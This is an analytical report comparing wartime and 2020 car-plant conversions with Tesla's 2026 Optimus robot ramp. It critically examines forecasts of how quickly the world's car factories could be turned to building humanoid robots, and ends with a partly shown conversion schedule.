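The pandemic had shut American car plants by late March 2020, so the carmakers had idle workers and floor space, as they had in February 1942. General Motors worked with Ventec Life Systems, a small ventilator maker near Seattle. Ford worked with GE Healthcare, which had licensed a simple ventilator from Airon, a small company in Florida.

| | General Motors and Ventec | Ford and GE Healthcare |
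|---|---|---|
| Plan announced | 20 March 2020 | 30 March 2020 |
| First units | Mid-April | Week of 20 April |
| Order completed | End of August | About the end of August |
| Total | 30,000 | About 50,000 |
| Plant | Electronic components plant in Kokomo, Indiana | Rawsonville components plant, Michigan |
| Existing design | Ventec's VOCSN, reduced to its ventilator function | Airon's pNeuton Model A |

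General Motors therefore took about four weeks to produce its first ventilator, and Ford took about three. No wartime plant was nearly as fast, measured from a firm order. Hudson's 29 days is similar, but that count began only after Hudson had cleared the plant floor.

General Motors delivered its 30,000 ventilators by the government's deadline. Ford had promised 50,000 by early July but needed almost two months more. Airon had been making three ventilators a day, and Ford planned to make 7,200 a week. Ford averaged about 2,700 a week over the whole run, including the slow opening weeks. Its Rawsonville plant may have reached 7,200 for a time, but it cannot have stayed there long.

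In both plants, workers at benches assembled and tested parts that mostly came from suppliers. This work did not need a car plant's presses, welding robots or conveyors. The carmakers supplied spare space, labour and, probably most valuable, purchasing departments that could find large quantities of several hundred different parts within days. This was more like the wartime use of carmakers' engineers than what Eastern Aircraft did at Linden.

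The job was also easy because a ventilator is small enough to carry, and both designs already worked and had regulatory approval in some form. Airon's runs on gas pressure and needs no electricity. A robot maker with a settled design and plentiful parts might start assembly about as quickly. But a humanoid robot needs motors and gears that nobody yet makes in the necessary numbers, and bench assembly does not produce them.

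In 2026 the Pentagon held talks with General Motors and Ford about producing weapons. Without an order date or a first unit, the talks are not yet evidence of how quickly car plants can convert.

### Tesla gives up two cars

In January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company would stop making the Model S and Model X at its factory in Fremont, California, that spring to make room for its Optimus robot. Tesla planned to start the first robot line before the end of the year and eventually to be able to build a million robots a year, according to techyes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings* (2026).

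Unlike the carmakers of 1941, Tesla could clear a whole production area with very little loss of car production or sales. It reports the Model S and Model X together with its Cybertruck pickup as "other models". Tesla built 50,514 of these in the year to March 2026, out of 1.7 million vehicles, according to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), so the Model S and Model X made up less than 3 percent of its output. In the third quarter of 2026, after production of the two cars had ended, it built 7,004 other models, about half as many as in the first quarter (Tesla, 2026).

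If the robot line reaches the planned million robots a year, it will make at least 20 robots for every car Tesla used to build in the same space. This ratio overstates how much more productive the floor would become, because the old lines were running well below capacity. Tesla had long listed that capacity as 100,000 cars a year, which would make the ratio ten to one.

The last Model S and Model X left the line in early May. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla moved their workers and engineers to the robot programme, along with dozens of people from the Model Y. The July update describes the old lines as "decommissioned" and the new ones as still being installed, but doesn't list which machines Tesla kept. A robot has no large body panels to press or paint, so Tesla probably had no use for most of the equipment. If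 so, it kept the building, the power supply and a trained workforce, but converted less of its machinery than General Motors did at Tarrytown.

On 21 October Tesla announced that production had begun. In July it had still expected to start "soon", so the line produced its first robots between two and a half and five and a half months after the last car. The changeover from trucks at Tarrytown took about three and a half months, so Tesla's pace was respectable but not unusual. The first robots came six to nine months after the January announcement, similar to the seven and nine months Eastern took.

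Neither count includes the almost five years Tesla had spent on the robot before it cleared the factory floor. Musk announced the robot in August 2021, and Tesla had built hundreds of earlier versions by the middle of 2025. The physical changeover took only a few months, but given the years of work before it, Fall's claim that modern car-parts factories begin planning a retooling five years ahead seems less pessimistic.

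### Several hundred robots a week

Tesla has not published its robot output. Its third-quarter report leaves the capacity entry for Optimus blank and gives no order or revenue figures for the robot, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (EconoTimes, 2026) also found no production target in the report.

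The best available figures come from The Information, a technology news site, as reported by Lambert. Tesla built a few dozen robots a week during small-batch testing in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August. Managers wanted a continuous automated line capable of more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. The eventual goal is about 20,000 a week, or the million a year in Musk's plan.

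The August figure is hard to reconcile with Tesla's own dates, since the company announced the start of production only in October. Tesla may have dated the start from the first robots that met its standard for mass production, which 易 reports as the October milestone. The August robots could then have come from a smaller line, or from finished sections of the new one while the rest was under construction. Chrysler and Fisher Body built their first tanks in much the same way. If Tesla did too, several hundred robots a week is good evidence that it can assemble the robot, but weaker evidence about the automated line.

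If "several hundred" means 400, that is 2 percent of the planned rate. If Tesla kept it up from August to the end of November, it built about 7,000 robots, though a stoppage or a faster increase in the autumn would change the total considerably.

Few of these robots do useful work. Most are used for testing, training and data collection, and the ones in Tesla's factories carry out specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. The version Tesla plans to sell is different and has to pass stricter durability tests. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. At 400 a week, building them would take six months to a year.

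Tesla is therefore the main customer for its own robots for now. This lets the company build robots before anyone else would buy them, much as the Army took B-24s that were good only for training. But output figures for 2026 and early 2027 will be a poor guide to how many robots other companies want.

### Hands, gears and missing suppliers

Optimus has about 10,000 parts, according to 易's account of Musk's remarks, nearly as many as the Wildcat fighter. The two counts may differ in how they include screws or bought-in assemblies, but they suggest that Optimus is closer in complexity to Eastern's aeroplane than to Cadillac's tank, which used an engine and gearbox that Cadillac already made.

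Tesla had no such advantage with the robot's hardest parts. "With Optimus, there is no supply chain," Musk told investors on a summer call transcribed by AllMind. Tesla had to create suppliers or make the parts itself. He expected the first stage of growth to be "quite flat and long" because so many parts were new.

The hands have caused the most trouble. Their fingers have to be soft enough to hold delicate objects and tough enough to survive constant use. One of Tesla's engineers was also concerned about the reliability of custom gears. Musk wants to be sure that a robot will not wear out after a month, according to Lambert. The Information also reports misaligned parts on the assembly line and suppliers that cannot maintain quality as volumes rise.

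A shortage of robot hands could delay production as the shortage of tracks delayed tank production in 1942, though the track makers already knew how to make a track that lasted. If suppliers can deliver motors, frames and batteries for 2,000 robots a week but only 800 good hands, Tesla can finish only 400 robots a week, because each needs two.

The robot's design is also still changing. In October Musk said that the "vast majority" of the million-a-year line was in place but that reaching the full rate would take "a year, maybe longer" (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). Tesla has installed most of its equipment for a robot whose hands may need new tooling. Ford likewise made steel dies for the B-24 while the bomber's design was still changing, which delayed production. Tesla's line may be flexible enough to avoid this, but Musk attributes the slow start to the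 unsettled design.

### What Tesla promised and what it built

Musk has forecast large numbers of robots for several years. In March 2025 he said he wanted to build 5,000 that year, up from a few dozen in 2024, according to heise online's *Optimus Bot*. Tesla later cut the goal to 2,000, according to reports summarised by the market research firm TrendForce.

Accounts differ on how many robots Tesla had built by the summer. Quartz (2025), again relying on The Information, gives a few hundred. DIGITIMES (2025), which follows Asian electronics suppliers, reports close to 1,000 by the end of May, with parts in hand for 1,200. The higher number may include robots that Tesla's managers did not consider finished. Even that was only a fifth of the original target, and Tesla then paused production for a redesign because the joint motors overheated, the transmissions wore out too soon and the batteries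 ran down too quickly.

| Target | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 5,000 robots in 2025 | Missed; a few hundred to about 1,000 by mid-2025, then a pause |
| "High production" in 2026, with robots for other companies | Early production only; outside deliveries now due around the end of 2027 |
| First production line started before the end of 2026 | Met in October |
| More than 1,000 a week by the end of 2026 | Several hundred a week in August; no later figure |
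| One million a year at Fremont | At least a year away in October |
| Ten million a year in Texas, long term | Factory under construction |

Tesla met the target that depended mostly on construction and missed those that depended on large numbers of working robots. Fortune (2026), which reports the earlier promise of "high production" in 2026, also recalls the Model 3 car. Musk wanted Tesla to build 5,000 a week by the end of 2017. Tesla reached that rate about six months late and went on to build far more. Musk's production forecasts have been better evidence of what Tesla intends to do than of when it will do it.

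Musk's latest date for large-scale production is around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). If he means the full 20,000 a week, Fremont would take 21 to 23 months from the January 2026 announcement to reach its planned rate, almost exactly as long as complicated products took during the war. No one has yet solved the problem of the hands, so a longer time seems more likely than a shorter one.

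This requires a 50-fold increase in output in 14 to 16 months, from 400 robots a week in August 2026 to 20,000 a week in the last quarter of 2027. Some war production grew even faster. Chrysler's tank plant increased its monthly output 54-fold in nine months, and Plymouth's output of Bofors guns rose 52-fold in ten. But Chrysler started from seven tanks a month, so its suppliers had to provide parts for fewer than 400 more tanks a month. Tesla's would have to provide parts for about 85,000 more robots a month, including 170,000 hands.

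### Other carmakers

Hyundai, the Korean carmaker that owns the robot company Boston Dynamics, announced in January 2026 that by 2028 it would have an American factory able to build 30,000 robots a year, 3 percent of Fremont's planned capacity. Hyundai described a new factory, so even if it opens on time, it will be evidence about new construction rather than conversion. The company intends to use Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid in its own car plants, so like Tesla, it would be its own first customer.

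XPeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars, said in November 2025 that it aimed to start mass-producing its IRON humanoid by the end of 2026. Lambert disputes Musk's claim that nobody is close to Tesla. He thinks XPeng and Boston Dynamics are at least as far along and face the same difficulties with hands, durability and AI. He may well be right about the robots themselves, but a company with a better robot can still be years behind in producing it. Neither Hyundai's capacity figure nor XPeng's starting date is a count of robots built.

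## Forecasts that turn car factories into robot factories

Tesla aims to make a million robots a year at Fremont, and some forecasters think the world's car factories could make about a thousand times as many. Benjamin Todd estimates that they could make a billion a year, perhaps in under five years, and Daniel Kokotajlo has guessed that superintelligent AI could reach that rate in about one year. Both cite the Second World War, as does Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*. Todd takes only a rough timescale from the war, while Kokotajlo uses the growth rate of aircraft production and Alexander uses the record of a single bomber plant.

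### Nine robots for every car

Todd made his estimate in January 2025 for a world in which robots can really replace people in physical jobs, so his five years start when that becomes true. He took the weight of all the cars the world builds in a year and worked out how many robots the same factories could build if half their capacity carried over:

90 million cars × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg a year

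135 billion kg × 0.5 ÷ 80 kg per robot = 844 million robots a year

Todd rounded this to a billion. He gave much less support for the five-year limit, with only a brief mention of the wartime switch, and he asked readers who knew about manufacturing how feasible a switch to robots would be.

Todd's converted factories would build about nine robots in place of each car. Tesla plans a similar ratio at Fremont, with ten robots for each car the old lines could build. But Denain and Rivière think a robot plant may need about as much floor space per unit as a car plant. They estimate that car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year and that humanoid plants would make about 0.09 robots. At that density, converting every car factory in the world would give about 81 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's estimate.

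Denain and Rivière's robot figure is also a projection. They based it on RoboFab, a plant where the robot maker Agility builds between 150 and 500 humanoids a year and aims to build 10,000. They assumed the plant would reach 60 percent of that target. Since nobody has yet run a large humanoid factory at its planned rate, the number of robots that could be built in the car industry's floor space is uncertain by a factor of about ten.

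Todd expected demand to keep up with production because robots would become very cheap. He started with a cost of about $100,000 per robot when roughly 10,000 were made a year, and assumed that every doubling of production would cut the cost by 20 percent. After ten doublings, a robot would cost about $10,000. If it lasted three years and worked around the clock, that would come to about 40 cents an hour, before maintenance, electricity and computing. AI Frontiers calculated that even a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour. Carmakers resisted conversion in 1941, but profits like that would give them little reason to do so again.

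Todd also gave a slower path, in case nobody can use the car factories. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 17 doublings, or 17 years if output doubles every year, as Tesla's car production did in many years. Once the car factories are full, further growth requires new factories. Todd suggests 30 percent a year as a minimum for that stage, because many large companies have sustained it. At that rate, production would take almost nine years to grow from one billion robots a year to the ten billion he thinks the world might eventually want.

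Todd guesses that superintelligence would make all this two to ten times faster than anything in the historical record. That would shorten the 17 years to between about 20 months and eight and a half years. The range is so wide that it affects the forecast more than anything he took from the war.

### Kokotajlo's five tenfold years

In reply to Todd, Kokotajlo estimated how fast robot production could grow in a world without superintelligence if governments wanted humanoid robots as badly as they had once wanted weapons. After a brief look at the data, he thought combat aircraft production had grown about tenfold in the first year or two of the war and then roughly doubled each year. He concluded that robot production might grow tenfold a year for a couple of years, and might rise from 10,000 a year to a billion a year in five years.

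The figure of a billion robots doesn't follow from the data he described. To reach it, production would have to grow tenfold every year for five years, and he had allowed for two such years at most. The table starts from 10,000 robots a year and applies different growth rates for five years. The last two rates are Denain and Rivière's averages for American wartime production.

| Growth in robot production | Robots a year after five years |
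|---|---|
| Tenfold every year | 1 billion |
| Tenfold a year for two years, then doubling | 8 million |
| Tenfold over two years in all, then doubling | 800,000 |
| 4.47-fold a year, as for tanks | 18 million |
| 2.8-fold a year, as for fighters | 1.7 million |

Even at the growth rate for tanks, output after five years would be less than 2% of a billion. Todd noticed this problem himself, and answered that growing tenfold a year for five years sounded like a lot and that wartime industry had not quite managed it.

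Two points support Kokotajlo's guess. Tank and aircraft production slowed partly because the armed services wanted no more, and robot makers might not run out of customers so soon. An average growth rate may also be the wrong measure when a whole industry changes product at once. Chrysler's Mound Road plant increased its output of a new Army truck a thousandfold in three months because it was already a truck plant. If robots were as similar to cars as one truck is to another, Todd's method of counting capacity would be better than Kokotajlo's method of extending a growth rate, but Tesla's trouble with hands and gears suggests they are not that similar.

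Kokotajlo also guessed that if superintelligent AI directed the work and governments waived the usual rules, production could reach a billion robots a year about a year after superintelligence arrived. He thought those robots would be much better than today's, and he presented all of these numbers as wild guesses. Todd agreed that a further fivefold speed-up from superintelligence sounded plausible.

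### A million robots a month

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, gives a much smaller number. In its scenario, superintelligent AI arrives near the end of 2027, and a year later factories are producing a million new robots a month. That is 12 million a year, or 1.2% of a billion. The factories are in special economic zones where the government has waived most regulations. The AI plans them and directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses.

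Making 12 million robots a year would take 1.4 percent of the world's car-making capacity by Todd's method, or about 15 percent using Denain and Rivière's figures for floor space. The car industry has enough room either way, so the forecast depends mainly on whether anyone could convert the factories and supply them with parts within a year.

Alexander explained the one-year estimate on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The fastest conversion he and Kokotajlo could find was the American switch to making bombers, which he said took about three years from the decision until factories were producing a bomber an hour. They thought superintelligence might do the same job three times faster if everything went right.

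Three years is correct for Willow Run, counted from Ford's letters of intent, but Willow Run was a new factory. Although Alexander mentioned that car companies had built some new plants, he described the three years as the time it took to convert car factories. The error doesn't weaken his forecast, because Eastern Aircraft converted car plants in only about two years. Superintelligence would have to work about twice as fast to finish in one year.

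Alexander also thought the wartime effort had wasted time, calling it "kind of a comedy of errors". Ford's steel dies and the lack of houses at Willow Run partly support this view. He expected superintelligence to avoid such mistakes and to be good at getting things through a bureaucracy. He added that OpenAI was already worth more than all the American car companies except Tesla combined, so an AI company could buy the factories. This would avoid a repeat of the long argument over conversion in 1940 and 1941.

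Patel assumed that a humanoid robot was far more sophisticated than a bomber. Alexander replied that a modern car factory is also far more sophisticated than the bomber plants were. Neither comparison shows how long a conversion would take. By Musk's count, Optimus has about as many parts as a Wildcat fighter, so a robot may not be the more complicated product. But modern machinery may take longer to adapt than the simple drill presses at Saginaw did.

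Kokotajlo later gave a different multiplier. He told 80,000 Hours that he and his colleagues had looked at how fast economies changed in wartime and guessed that superintelligence could change them about five times faster. To arrive at one year, a threefold speed-up requires a wartime conversion of three years, and a fivefold speed-up requires one of five. The two men may have been describing different things, one a single plant and the other the whole economy. But the different multipliers suggest that they were surer of the one-year answer than of either number used to reach it.

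Kokotajlo expected a large speed-up because the best people are already much faster than other very good people. He argued that if Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, then human ability is not close to any natural limit, and superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. This argument is reasonable for management but applies less well to the time a machine takes to cut a die or a gear.

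Suppose a conversion takes 36 months, with 18 months of design, planning and negotiation followed by 18 months of physical work such as building machines and running them in. If AI makes the first half five times faster, it takes about three and a half months. To finish in a year, the physical work would then have to take eight and a half months, about half as long as before. If it still took 18 months, the conversion would take almost 22. The forecast therefore depends on better machines, or many more of them, as well as better managers.

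The factories would also all need the same parts at the same time. At Fremont's planned rate, making a million robots a month would take 12 production lines. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes enough reducers, the gearboxes between a robot's motors and its joints, for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. The forecast would require 24 times as many, unless many of the robots were simpler types. They think reducer output could grow 10 to 30 times by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027 and ordinary people ran the factories. That range includes the required increase, but over about three years, while *AI 2027* allows one.

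### Forecasts that do not rest on the war

Todd said his calculation would contain little new for anyone who had followed Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI. The Dwarkesh Podcast's summary of its 2023 interview with Shulman lists, among other topics, how quickly "robots produced from existing factories could take over the economy". One can argue from the similarity of car and robot parts, without mentioning 1942, that existing factories could make robots. The war matters only as evidence of how long the change would take.

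*AI 2027* opens its appendix on how fast a robot economy could double with the wartime conversion of car factories, which illustrates how the growth would start. It bases its estimate of the doubling time on modern car factories instead. A car factory today produces roughly its own weight in cars in under a year, so an economy of robots and factories might be able to reproduce itself about as fast. The appendix also cites plants and insects that double in weeks as a sign that much faster growth is physically possible. However, a car is much easier to make than the machinery in a car factory, so the weight comparison is a generous measure of how fast factories could reproduce themselves.

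Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, also estimates a first doubling time of about a year, but without relying on the wartime precedent. One of its two estimates starts from the value that American manufacturers add each year, which is about half the value of their buildings and machines. At that rate, manufacturing could in principle reproduce its own buildings and machines in two years. The note forecasts that cheap AI labour will shorten this to a year or less.

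They also estimate how soon a robot could earn the cost of building another. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, at twice the average pace, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000. If it costs $100,000, it would pay for a copy of itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years, because growth that fast would require building new factories in weeks rather than years. They then shorten it to about a year, assuming that AI removes much of the labour cost.

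A doubling time of one year is no faster than Todd's slow path, and at that pace it would take 17 years to get from 10,000 robots a year to a billion a year. Forethought forecasts faster growth only because it expects the technology to improve as production grows. It thinks the growth rate will double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, and its figure for the whole economy is three. If three also held for yearly output, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. All 17 would take just under six years.

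That is close to Todd's five years, though the method is completely different. It ignores shortages of raw materials, and it assumes that a few thousand robots could begin to reproduce the whole chain of factories behind them, which seems unlikely without a lot of help from the existing economy. But if Forethought is right about the improvement, the forecast could still be right even if car factories turned out to be useless for making robots.

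Aschenbrenner (2024), whose essay *Situational Awareness* is often mentioned alongside these forecasts, predicts a race to build advanced AI that will release national security forces "not seen in half a century", which dates back to the Cold War. His prediction is about political will, which might lead a government to order a conversion, but it can't be used to estimate how long the conversion would take.

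### What critics said and how the forecasters answered

Readers of Todd's estimate pointed out that people would still want cars, and would pay more for them if factories stopped making them. Todd answered that converting half the factories would still give half a billion robots a year, a difference that hardly matters in an estimate meant to be right only to the nearest factor of ten. He is right about the arithmetic, but the objection has more force against his timing. As the supply of cars fell, the owners of the remaining factories would earn more from making them, and might convert later or not at all unless robots were as profitable as Todd expects.

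A more damaging objection was that a robot has many more motors and joints per kilogram than a car. Todd agreed that he should have halved his estimate to allow for this, which gives about 420 million robots a year. Even that may still be too high. One reader thought the gap between a car factory and a modern robot factory could be much wider than the gap between a wartime car factory and a bomber plant. Kokotajlo disagreed, arguing that cars and humanoids use the same basic components made to similar tolerances, and that Tesla was already building Optimus. Musk later said that the robot had no supply chain, which is evidence against Kokotajlo's claim about components.

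Making a billion robots a year might require battery makers to double their output, but probably wouldn't take ten times the lithium the world now produces, as was also suggested. Denain and Rivière put battery production at 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, enough to give each of a billion robots 2 kilowatt-hours if no batteries went to other uses. At the 0.3 kilowatts Todd gives for Optimus, such a battery would last more than six hours. One with ten times the capacity would last almost three days, which few owners would need. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he had looked into several similar claims about particular minerals and found none that changed the basic story.

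Maintenance may be a bigger problem than Todd assumed. He put its cost at a third of a robot's price each year. A critic compared the robot to a car driven almost without a break, which would cover about a million miles in three years instead of 45,000. By that comparison, a robot would need about 22 times as much maintenance as an ordinary car, costing more than twice the robot's price every year. For a $10,000 robot, that comes to about $2.50 an hour, still far less than a worker's wage, so customers would probably keep buying robots. But the repairs would use motors and gears that factories also needed for new robots.

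Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours in September 2025, doubted that people would do everything physically possible. She said that AI companies are not now doing everything they could to get more computing power, because it is not their top priority, and that lobbying, regulation and slow learning hold back even profitable technologies. Kokotajlo said that governments would treat robot production as a matter of national survival once a rival had superintelligence, and that investors would want the profits in any case. He agreed that ordinary obstacles would slow the change "enormously", and said that was why it took a whole year in *AI 2027*. Similar obstacles existed during the war, so he thought the wartime timings already included such delays.

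That is a good answer for obstacles that the war effort shared with a robot programme, such as slow officials and labour shortages. It is weaker for the robot's own parts, because wartime factories were mostly copying weapons that already worked, and the wartime timings do not include the years it takes to make a new kind of hand durable.

Some critics object that the 10,000 robots a year from which Todd and Kokotajlo begin are not good enough to do most human jobs, so the growth in useful robots may not have started. Kokotajlo thought the robots mainly lacked software, and Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, leans the same way in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. She compares humanoids to self-driving cars, which she thinks also needed mostly better AI. The other speaker had written that AI might be clever enough to sustain itself within ten years but would still lack the bodies.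 Cotra replied that the bodies might already exist if better AI could operate current robots, since companies were making about 10,000 a year and the number was growing.

Patel gave the longest estimate. Kokotajlo asked him when robots and automated factories could keep going without any people if superintelligence existed in early 2028. Patel suggested about 2040, a gap of 12 years, compared with roughly one in *AI 2027*. He said he would need to work through the numbers, and he was answering a harder question than how soon factories could build a million robots a month.

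### Estimates made in 2026

Denain and Rivière's forecast, published in April 2026, is the most careful attempt to use wartime growth. They compared how fast production grew before and after a sudden rise in demand. The yearly growth factor rose from 1.25 to 2.8 for American fighter production and from 2.57 to 4.47 for tank production. From these and other cases, they concluded that a surge in demand multiplies this factor by 1.4 to 2.2.

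They then supposed that robots became very useful at the end of 2027, when humanoid production would be about 200,000 a year and doubling every nine months. Three years of wartime acceleration would bring it to between 10 million and 30 million a year. If the same growth lasted five years, the period Todd allows, production would reach between 110 million and a billion a year. But the top of that range requires output to multiply by five and a half every year, faster than the average in any of their wartime cases. It comes from applying a wartime multiplier to a product already growing very quickly from a tiny base.

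The authors trust their own range less than the lower figures from a direct look at factories and parts. They consider 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 million to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively. These estimates leave out superintelligence and robots that build other robots, so they do not contradict *AI 2027*. They are a better guide to the production rate that superintelligence would have to improve on in that scenario.

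According to Fortune (2026), Bank of America, a more conventional forecaster, projects shipments of 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. The 2030 figure is only a little below the bottom of Denain and Rivière's range, even though it does not assume a sudden leap in ability or a wartime effort.

Kokotajlo has revised his dates for AI more clearly than his view of factories. In September 2025 his median date for human-level AI was 2029. By July 2026 he expected AI to fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. *AI 2040*, a new scenario from the AI Futures Project, which he founded, puts superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing to delay it. If factories still needed a year after superintelligence to reach a million robots a month, they would get there in about 2031 instead of 2028.

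*AI 2040* is mainly a recommendation that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. In its scenario, the economy still grows by about 85 percent a year in 2032 and 2033, and governments ration computing power to limit growth to one doubling a year. They would need this limit only if AI and robots could otherwise expand the economy faster, so Kokotajlo and his colleagues do not seem to have become much more cautious about how quickly factories can grow.

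## A worked schedule for turning a car plant into a robot plant

In estimating a billion robots a year, Todd assumes that half of the car industry's capacity would still be useful after a switch to robots. Half is plausible for a car plant's floor space and workforce but much too high for its machines. If another company has already proven the robot's design, a plant might reach its planned production rate about 22 months after the decision to convert it. If the design is still changing, the plant might take three and a half years.

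### What each shop could make

A humanoid's largest cost is its actuators, the units of motor, gearbox and sensors that move its joints. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts them at 40 to 60 percent of the cost of the parts, other sensors at 10 to 20 percent and computers at 10 to 15 percent. The frame and the battery account for 5 to 10 percent each.

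No carmaker has published a list of the machines it reused for robots, so the entries below are estimates based on the size and type of parts each shop makes.

| Shop | Useful for a robot | Little or no use |
|---|---|---|
| Presses | Smaller presses, with new dies, for covers and brackets | Large presses for doors and roofs |
| Body welding | Some robot arms, for moving and testing parts | Fixtures and welding guns for a steel shell |
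| Paint | A small coating line | Tanks and ovens the size of a car body |
| Machining | Lathes, mills and grinders for housings, shafts and ordinary gears | Machines for one engine or axle part |
| Motors | Winding and testing skills, some machines | Tooling for large drive motors |
| Batteries | Equipment for joining cells into packs | Tooling for packs as long as a car |
| Final assembly | Floor, power, stores, some conveyors, workers | Lifts and fixtures for whole cars |

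The presses, welding lines and paint shop fill much of a car plant, but they could help only with the robot's frame and covers. The machining and motor shops could do more. McKinsey lists motors, power electronics, magnets and bearings among the parts that humanoids share with electric cars. But carmakers buy many of these parts from suppliers instead of making them in their own plants.

A car plant has no machines for making the hardest parts of many humanoids. These include strain-wave gears, which are compact gearboxes with a flexible toothed ring, and planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong straight push. Only a few companies make either part at the required precision. McKinsey expects production of strain-wave gears to grow slowly because it requires dedicated tooling, precise measuring equipment and long testing before a customer accepts the gears.

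A robot designer can avoid some of these parts. The G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, uses cheaper planetary gears, in which small gears turn around a central one. Shin (2026), in *A Closer Look at a 18 Million Won Chinese Humanoid Robot*, reports a securities firm's estimate that the G1's parts cost 41,574 yuan, or about $5,700, with its 23 joints making up 66 percent of that. The firm allowed only about 3,000 yuan more for assembly and processing. A carmaker that converted its final assembly line and bought everything else would therefore be doing one of the cheapest steps.

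A company can assemble thousands of humanoids without anything like a car plant's equipment. In its share prospectus, Unitree (2026) reports building 3,701 humanoids and 21,122 four-legged robots in the first nine months of 2025. At the end of that period, it owned machinery that had cost only 10.3 million yuan, about $1.4 million. Suppliers did some of the machining, plastic moulding and motor winding, and mechanical parts made up nearly half of Unitree's spending on materials. To build a million humanoids, someone would have to buy many more machines to make the parts.

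### Does half the capacity carry over?

Conversion efficiency is the share of a factory's old capacity that remains usable for the new product. Suppose that the press, welding and paint shops hold 60 percent of a carmaker's equipment by value, and that a tenth of the equipment in those shops can be used to make robots. Even if all the other equipment could be reused, the total would be only 46 percent. If half of it could be reused, the total would be 26 percent. The 60 percent is an assumption, but the total could reach Todd's 50 percent only if those three shops held a smaller share or their machines were much more adaptable.

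The best wartime figure for reuse comes from Tarrytown, where General Motors reused 40 percent of its stored car-body equipment. Aircraft wings are large sheet-metal structures, so they suited a body plant better than robot joints would. According to the technology site Noqta, Tesla took apart the entire old assembly line at Fremont in 46 days, so it probably reused much less.

An estimate that 20 percent of the machines can be kept seems reasonable for a carmaker that also makes its own motors, gears and battery packs. A plant that only presses, welds, paints and assembles might keep 5 percent. The estimate of 50 percent for the building, power supply and workforce may even be too low.

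Unitree's leases give a rough check on floor space. In the autumn of 2025 it rented about 395,000 square feet in Hangzhou for production, research and offices. At the nine-month pace it was building about 33,000 robots a year, or 0.08 per square foot, close to the 0.09 that Denain and Rivière projected for humanoids. But most of Unitree's robots were four-legged and smaller than a person, and offices took up some of the space.

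### Why weight is a poor measure

Todd measured capacity in kilograms, which works only if a kilogram of robot takes about as much work as a kilogram of car. A press can form several kilograms of car door in a few strokes. The G1's knee joint weighs about one kilogram, but China Amass' *Deep Dismantling of Unitree G1 Knee Joint Actuator* shows that it contains a motor, a two-stage gearbox, two encoders (sensors that measure rotation), crossed-roller bearings and a drive circuit. Workers have to cut, wind, assemble and test these parts.

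A hypothetical carmaker shows how much the choice of measure matters. It builds 300,000 cars a year, each weighing 1,500 kilograms and needing 1,000 minutes on its machines. An 80-kilogram robot needs 500 minutes on the same machines. If half of the capacity carries over, the two measures give:

By weight: 300,000 × 1,500 kg × 0.5 ÷ 80 kg = 2.8 million robots a year

By machine time: 300,000 × 1,000 minutes × 0.5 ÷ 500 minutes = 300,000 robots a year

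The robot needs half as much machine time as the car but over nine times as much per kilogram, so the forecast by weight is too high by a factor of more than nine.

The real ratio is uncertain, but cost gives a rough idea. The parts for a G1, which weighs about 35 kilograms, cost around $160 a kilogram. Todd puts the cost of making a car at about $10,000, or $7 a kilogram, so the robot is more than 20 times as expensive for its weight. Some of that difference comes from electronics and small production runs, so the difference in manufacturing work is probably smaller.

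Factories would probably also need many more motors to build robots than to build cars. Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and 50 in its latest hands, according to McKinsey. If nine robots replaced each car, as Todd's calculation implies, factories would have to make about 700 actuators for every car they gave up. An electric car has a few drive motors at most, and perhaps several dozen small ones for windows, seats and pumps.

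The next table applies three conversion efficiencies to Todd's figure of 135 billion kilograms of cars a year. The columns cover cases where a kilogram of robot takes the same work as a kilogram of car, twice as much, or ten times as much.

| Conversion efficiency | Same work per kg | Twice the work | Ten times the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 84 million robots a year | 42 million | 8 million |
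| 20 percent | 338 million | 169 million | 34 million |
| 50 percent | 844 million | 422 million | 84 million |

With 20 percent efficiency and ten times the work, the world's car factories could build about 34 million robots a year. That is 4 percent of Todd's unrounded figure, but nearly three times the 12 million a year in *AI 2027*. The car industry would be big enough for that scenario under most of these assumptions, if other companies could supply the gears, sensors and chips that car factories do not make.

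### A schedule for one plant

The schedule below is for a plant designed to build 200,000 robots a year. It starts when the company has decided to convert and has the money. In the fast case, another company already builds the robot in quantity and hands over complete drawings. In the slow case, the company is still changing its own new design. Each duration comes from a wartime or recent example.

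| Step | Fast case | Taken from | Slow case | Taken from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check drawings, order tools | 2 months; done by month 2 | Tarrytown, order to machine purchases, 1942 | 7 months; done by month 7 | Ford, letters of intent to first B-24 parts |
| Wait for tools | 6 months; month 8 | Shortest usual wartime wait | 12 months; month 19 | Longest usual wartime wait |
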